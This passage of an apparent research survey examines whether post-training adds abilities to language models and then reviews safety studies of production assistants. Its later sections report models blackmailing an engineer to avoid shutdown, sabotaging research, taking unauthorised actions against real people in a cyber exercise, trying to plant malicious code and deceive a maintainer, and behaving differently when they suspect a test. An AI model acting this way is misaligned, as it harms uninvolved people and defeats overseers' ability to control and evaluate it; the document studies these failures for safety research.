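| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

Most of the gap between GPT-4's base and tuned versions came from the second turn, where the base model scored 5.04 and the tuned one 9.03. URIAL's examples all end after one exchange, so they give the model little evidence of how a conversation continues. Adding a second turn to the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still short of the tuned version's 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. Sampling settings also accounted for some of URIAL's success. With the settings Lin's group had used, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without examples and 7.00 with them.

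Hewitt and colleagues looked for the least training that would make a model follow instructions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's replies without the requests, and on several narrow tasks. They used another model to compare the resulting models with a version trained on both LIMA's requests and replies. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
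| LIMA's replies without the requests | 43.3% |
| Mathematical word problems | 23.7% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |

The base model must already have been able to match replies to requests. Given a request, it assigned the real reply a higher probability than a random other reply 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned model did (77.4%). Tuning only had to make replies of that kind more probable. Prompting gave a similar result in the MT-Bench study, where three answers without their questions helped Mistral 7B v0.2 almost as much as three complete examples.

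The model trained on poems wrote ordinary prose when asked about other things, but the one trained on chess answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues also reached a win rate of 24.4% without training, using three handwritten rules. The rules made a reply more likely to end as it grew longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. Llama 2's pretraining data may have included instructions, but an early OLMo model, whose developers hadn't deliberately included any, gave similar results. These experiments show how easily instruction following appears, but they weren't designed to test whether the model had become better at anything difficult.

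### Format saturates before reasoning

On harder tasks, a model can learn how to present an answer without learning how to get it right. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that about 100 examples improved a model's style and formatting, but it could still give well-formatted wrong answers to mathematics questions. Its reasoning kept improving with more examples. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar division in the base version of OLMo 2 1B, where a little supervised training taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning improved the reasoning.

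Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on how good the model is supposed to become. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore include a target score δ in their definition. The complexity of a task T for a model with parameters θ is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ },

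where P is a program that may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters. The model itself compresses any text in the program, so a token to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Examples the model finds predictable add little to the length.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Olmo 3 32B scored below 30% after the first stage of pretraining. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised this to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of the skill. But a program of about 151 kilobytes reached only 78.4%, and longer ones hardly improved on it.

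Post-training raised the best GSM8K score for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, from 58.4% to 82.8%, and made good performance easier to reach. The base version needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its maximum, whereas the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about a kilobyte. Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar problems, because the post-training data included GSM8K's training set. The program lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs that work as well may exist.

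### "Echo Chamber": reinforcement learning on a known corpus

To find out whether reinforcement learning selects something from pretraining, researchers need to know what the pretraining contained. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on public mathematical text. They added up to three sets of solved problems, without a chat template:

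- TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions, each written as a Python function with the same name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million solutions, with Python code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solutions in ordinary language.

The format of an answer thus shows which kind of training document the model is continuing. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Nearly every model soon settled on one format.

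| Model | Solved problems in pretraining | Format after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | TinyGSM |
| 1 billion | All three sets | Ordinary language |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM, four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 |

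The small model trained on all three sets switched to TinyGSM within the first pass over the questions, as its accuracy rose fastest. The larger model came to use ordinary language, although this was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. It still finished with higher accuracy than the small model. The researchers suggest that larger models can reason better in words, while small ones depend on simple code.

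A format's initial frequency and accuracy don't fully predict whether it will dominate after reinforcement learning. With four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, the small model began with 62% of its answers in that format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's came to dominate. With eight passes, the initial shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was again more accurate, yet OpenMathInstruct1's dominated. The eight-pass model ended with lower accuracy, which fell further late in training. Reinforcement learning can therefore favor the less accurate document type and leave the model worse than it could have been.

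If training with a KL penalty reached its optimum, the model would usually keep more than one format, because every format that gives correct answers earns the same reward. The collapse to one format probably comes from the training process, because a format with an early lead supplies more of the rewarded samples. A penalty ten times as large preserved some answers in ordinary language without much change in accuracy.

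Selection doesn't explain all of the improvement. A small model pretrained only on TinyGSM had no other set of solutions to choose from, but it still improved with post-training, and its code became more uniform. The 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a harder test, after post-training only on GSM8K questions. GPT-4.5, used to compare answers from before and after post-training, classified most of the corrected errors as misreadings or faulty logic, not arithmetic.

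### Choosing a strategy and improving it

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) separate the two processes with an artificial task. The problems use arithmetic modulo 11 with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers, so ordinary mathematical practice helps less. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, which suits working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which suits undoing the operations from the end.

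The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on examples of one or both strategies, using problems with two to five steps. They then applied reinforcement learning and tested the models on problems with six to nine steps.

| Strategies in the examples | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
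| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

A model that knew both strategies learned to match each problem with the right one within about 40 training steps. Unlike the models in *Echo Chamber*, it kept both. Improving a strategy took longer and required harder problems, and reinforcement learning never produced a strategy that a model lacked. A model that knew only the backward strategy, for example, rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that suited that strategy but stayed at about 12% on the others.

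Combining skills gave a similar result. If the examples included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without such examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. The starting model had also already been tuned, so the experiment doesn't show what pretraining alone had supplied.

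### The pass@k dispute

The wider dispute is about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model couldn't solve in many attempts. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

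Suppose half the problems on a test are easy and half are hard. A base model solves the easy ones in 50% of attempts and the hard ones in 2%. Reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 82% |

The trained model does much better than the base model when each gets one attempt at a problem, and much worse when each gets 64. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such a crossover in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They also found that the base models could already generate the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation,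 which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, added new ways of reasoning.

Later studies report the same pattern. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training can make a model stop solving problems that the base model solved only rarely. A method designed to prevent this got most of its advantage from keeping those problems solvable. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The drop in pass@64 is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning "does not expand" a model's abilities. The two figures equal 20/30 and 19/30, so if the test had 30 problems, the difference is a single problem.

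Pass@k also gives credit for lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 6% chance of finding the right one at least once in 64 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses, so a lower pass@k at large k need not mean that the model reasons worse.

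An average can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During reinforcement learning, the model began solving some of them but stopped solving other problems that it once could. A few of these gains could be chance, because a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. A second set of 256 attempts by the base model would show how many. But training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests, which is harder to attribute to chance.

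*Echo Chamber* contains evidence both that post-training draws out existing abilities and that it adds new ones. The small model's pass@64 on GSM8K fell slightly, but the 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three sets improved from 25.1% to 38.2% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. The gains on the 90 most recent problems are less reliable, because the paper lists the same base model at 0% in one comparison and 10% in another.

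### How familiar steps can make a new ability

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how sharpening old skills could make new problems solvable. If a solution needs n steps and the model gets each one right with probability s, it completes the solution with probability sⁿ. For 20 steps, increasing s from 50% to 90% raises the chance of success from about one in a million to 12%. No single step is new, but the base model would have little chance of solving the problem in 1,000 attempts. This counts as creation under Li and Liu's definition, which allows only a finite budget.

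Rewards for partial progress offer another way past the base model's limit. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts. They had a copy of the model compare each attempt with a human solution and score its progress from 1 to 5, rather than rewarding only correct answers. The model being trained did not see the solution. Both pass@1 and pass@k improved, and the model became a better starting point for ordinary reinforcement learning. The human solutions supplied new information through the scores, so the improvement didn't depend on the model finding a complete answer by luck.

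### Long training runs and current systems

Short training runs may understate what reinforcement learning can add. The run in *What Broke & Why* had reached 200 steps, and those in *Select and Improve* lasted at most 1,000. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no new strategies, but they point to ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training on difficult problems, as a case where new abilities seem to emerge.

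Current AI systems have proved major open theorems. The corpus can't have contained those proofs, so the systems did more than select a finished answer. Even if they only combined steps their base models already knew, as a supporter of the strong claim could argue, they had to carry out those steps reliably. With 1,000 independent steps, a model that is 90% reliable on each would succeed about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts, while one that is 99.9% reliable would succeed 37% of the time. These figures exaggerate the difficulty because real systems can notice and correct mistakes, but training them to do so would also extend what they can achieve. If post-training supplies much of that reliability, describing post-training as a choice of format leaves out most of what it does.

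The theorems alone don't show how much post-training contributed, because larger base models, proof checkers and long searches could also account for part of the success. A direct test would be to give the base model behind such a system the same tools and computing budget, along with the best prompt anyone can find, but leading developers generally don't release those base models.

Open models have other limitations. Many of these studies use Qwen, whose developers don't disclose the synthetic mathematics in its pretraining data, so a strategy that seems new may already have been in that data. Olmo 3's data is public, but its base model has already been trained on instructions and worked reasoning. *Echo Chamber* uses a fully known corpus, but that corpus also includes solved problems, and the models have at most 1 billion parameters. None of these studies combines a fully known corpus,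 a large base model that hasn't been trained on instructions or worked solutions, and a long reinforcement learning run.

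## Evidence from production assistants

Commercial assistants go through far more post-training than most research models, but outsiders can't inspect the data. They learn about it mainly from developers' experiments and from investigations of failures.

### Describing the assistant in documents

Post-training mostly consists of examples of what the Assistant says. Developers can also train a model on documents that describe the Assistant, written like ordinary pretraining text. Marks and colleagues cite two experiments of this kind. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model replied in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although they had never trained it on examples of German replies. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained Llama Nemotron, an open model, on documents stating that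 Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when the researchers told it that it was being evaluated or when it could infer this.

In terms of the mixture formula, the documents changed how the model continues text by a particular speaker, and the prompt determined whether the model inferred that speaker. Copying doesn't explain the German replies well, because the training text described the habit in English. The type hints also depended on whether the model inferred that it was being tested.

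### A test that reads like a story

Anthropic has used such documents against a more serious problem. In 2025 it reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and tested remedies, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Both models finished pretraining before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so their pretraining data could not have included accounts of them.

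Kutasov and colleagues think the model mistook the prompt for the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI character in one, a pattern it had probably learned from science fiction. They attribute the mistake to Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which took the form of ordinary chats without the software tools that the dilemmas provide. In a dilemma about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name Claude seems to have evoked part of the trained character, but the rate of misbehavior was still high when the scenario used it.

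If this explanation is right, changing what a model has read about AIs should change its behavior even when its chat training stays the same. Marks and colleagues recommend adding better AI role models to the training data than HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Kutasov's group tried this by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. They then trained the model on a generic set of chats. The model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chats, although the stories did not deal specifically with blackmail or similar temptations. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

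It is less clear what the model learned from the stories. Many of them showed an AI setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations, but Kutasov and colleagues think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well. Training on stories about equally admirable humans would help show whether the stories had changed the model's expectations of AIs or of characters in general.

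### Reasons and refusals

The same study also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations. The table gives the model's average rate of misconduct across three dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens (millions) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model's own well-behaved replies | 30 | 15% |
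| Similar dilemmas, with replies that discuss ethics | About 30 | 3% |
| More of the replies that discuss ethics | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | 1% |

To get replies that discussed ethics, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, such as one to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed the instruction before training. Without it, the model often ignored the chance to misbehave and continued its task. An indifferent assistant might do the same, so such a reply is weak evidence about character. Suppose a principled assistant always declines to misbehave and an indifferent one declines 80% of the time. Declining then favours the principled one by only 1.25 to 1. If they give moral reasons in 60% and 5% of cases respectively, a reply with moral reasons favours the principled one by 12 to 1.

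By that arithmetic, thousands of bare refusals should also have been decisive, but they weren't. Surprise explains this better. The model had written those replies itself, so it already gave them a high probability, and training on them changed it little. A reply written under an instruction is less probable once the instruction is removed, so training on it should change the model more. Both explanations also fit the result of reversing inoculation prompting. Placing an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved replies reduced misconduct further. Good conduct under such an instruction is both more surprising and stronger evidence of good character.

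Separate audits give a clearer reason to prefer training on advice. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered misconduct on the test but not on a broader automated assessment. The model trained on advice did best on that assessment's overall measure of misalignment, even though the user faced the dilemma in its training conversations and Claude only gave an opinion. Production models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

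The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each reply to match the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of 1%. This difference is hard to explain if the low rate was mainly due to the subject of the conversations.

What a model learns in safety training also seems to be partly tied to the kind of text it was trained on. Kutasov's group added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the chats used in reinforcement learning. The tools were of no use in those chats, and a human user was always present, but scores on the dilemmas still improved faster. The tool descriptions may have made the training text look more like the test.

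### Knowing a character and being it

Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to do better on the blackmail test, so they had learned more than how to recite it. In a small Claude model, the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

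But a model can learn about a character without fully adopting it. After this training, models still answered questions about Claude's views differently from questions about their own, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour, between pretraining and fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on the specification. This is what one would expect if models treat fine-tuning examples as evidence and combine it with their prior beliefs about the assistant. Improvements in behaviour from earlier training may not last, though. *Alignment Pretraining* varied the text about AI in the pretraining data, and even the models that had behaved better became misaligned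 after narrow fine-tuning.

In a more recent and less encouraging assessment from Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on artificial dilemmas is one example. The results with advice and stories are more hopeful, but they come mainly from older, smaller models, and a finite set of tests may miss situations where a newer model would fail.

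### Ancestors, a laptop and a blazer

In ordinary use, assistants sometimes say things that look like mistaken inferences about who is speaking. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Marks and colleagues also cite a 2025 report by Chowdhury and colleagues that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made mistakes copying from the screen. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such statements to the human characters the Assistant is based on.

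Some of these cases have simpler explanations. Articles about human evolution commonly say "our ancestors", so the topic alone may prompt the phrase. o3 may have been imitating programmers, who often write that they have run some code, but reinforcement learning could also have rewarded it for sounding as if it had checked its work. The blazer is better evidence of a human character, because describing one's clothes doesn't help sell snacks.

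Displays of emotion can be just as unhelpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Developers are unlikely to have rewarded this, and a panicking human player would also reason poorly. But a difficult position could have caused both the panic and the poor reasoning.

In another case, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips", a standard example in stories and arguments about dangerous AI. As Marks and colleagues point out, nothing in Claude's post-training is likely to have encouraged that goal, so the answer probably came from pretraining. But the unfinished sentence already implied that the assistant had a secret goal. The completion therefore indicates what the model has learned as a typical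 villain, and is little evidence of how likely it is to act like one unprompted.

Case reports like these show that a behaviour can occur, and an odd detail may suggest which part of the corpus the behaviour came from. They can't show how often it occurs, because nobody collects the replies in which it doesn't. To identify the cause, researchers have to rerun the conversation with one thing changed.

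### An incident replayed with different facts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this after an incident in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, such tests are deliberately permissive, with internet access allowed and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of these, it tried to get malicious code into an unrelated software project and to deceive the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

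Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", which suggests it took them for characters in the exercise, much as Claude 4 may have taken the blackmail test for a story. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the harmful step and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the results of its actions. In separate runs, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

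After about four added statements, the model said more often than not that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still went ahead in every sample, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This is strong evidence that Mythos 5 didn't act as it did only because it thought the maintainer was fictional. If it had, the statements that changed its answers should also have changed its actions. The explicit ban stopped the model most of the time, so it wasn't ignoring the summary. However, the attack rate was already at its maximum, which could hide a small effect of the statements.

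Mythos 5 could still have acted on a different inference about the document. A direct question makes the text a question-and-answer exchange, where a careful answer is likely. The summary instead describes an agent well into an attack, which will most likely continue. Codex behaved somewhat similarly when it wrote worse code after buggy examples, even though a comment asked for correct code. On this reading, Mythos 5 misjudged what kind of agent was acting, rather than whether the maintainer was real. The replay doesn't test this, but researchers could by removing the earlier attack steps from the summary while keeping the facts the same.

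Järviniemi and colleagues propose instead that the model engages in a form of motivated reasoning, favouring whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, when Mythos 5 noticed that the software project contained a file of instructions for Claude, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human who programs with Claude's help would have the same file, so it is almost no evidence either way. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic.

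A strong expectation that such exercises are artificial would also push errors in that direction. But it wouldn't explain why, as the task went on, the model claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated, even though it had found no good evidence for this. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

Models other than Mythos 5 also showed a mismatch between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the replay often went ahead in circumstances where they said, when asked, that going ahead would harm real people. On the narrower question of whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in only three models. Models explicitly considered possible harm in only 11–57% of the runs in which they went ahead, depending on the model.

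Other incidents are easier to explain as misjudgements of the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The prompt was therefore false evidence about its own source, like a wrong label on a training document. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe. Few case reports include such a count, but it can't be turned into a useful rate because most of those transcripts probably offered no comparable opportunity for unauthorised access.

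### When a model recognises a test

To measure how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated exercises, each with a clearly stated target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none.

A model can have a low rate for reasons other than restraint. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, it mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. By contrast, the newer Claude models usually reasoned that going further would be harmful or outside the task.

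But those newer models were also more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, but identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The later models may have behaved better because they had better values or because they were better at recognising tests, and we can't tell which from this experiment. Hua's type hints are a small, deliberate example of conduct that depends on recognising a test.

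Thinking that the setting is artificial can also make a model behave worse. It may do things it would avoid in a real setting, so a test could overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% rate may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do on a real network, although the attacks were still outside the task it had been given. But some models have said that they were in a simulation while doing real work. For that reason, the researchers advise treating misconduct in tests as important evidence even when the model says that the setting is simulated.

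All these rates depend on models writing down what they suspect, which they may do less often in future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Researchers have therefore begun to look for signs of recognition in activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description that preserves more information allows a better reconstruction.

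When the researchers used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Counting only the suspicions that a model writes down would have missed these cases. The method's training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so a plausible description could still be wrong, and the researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.
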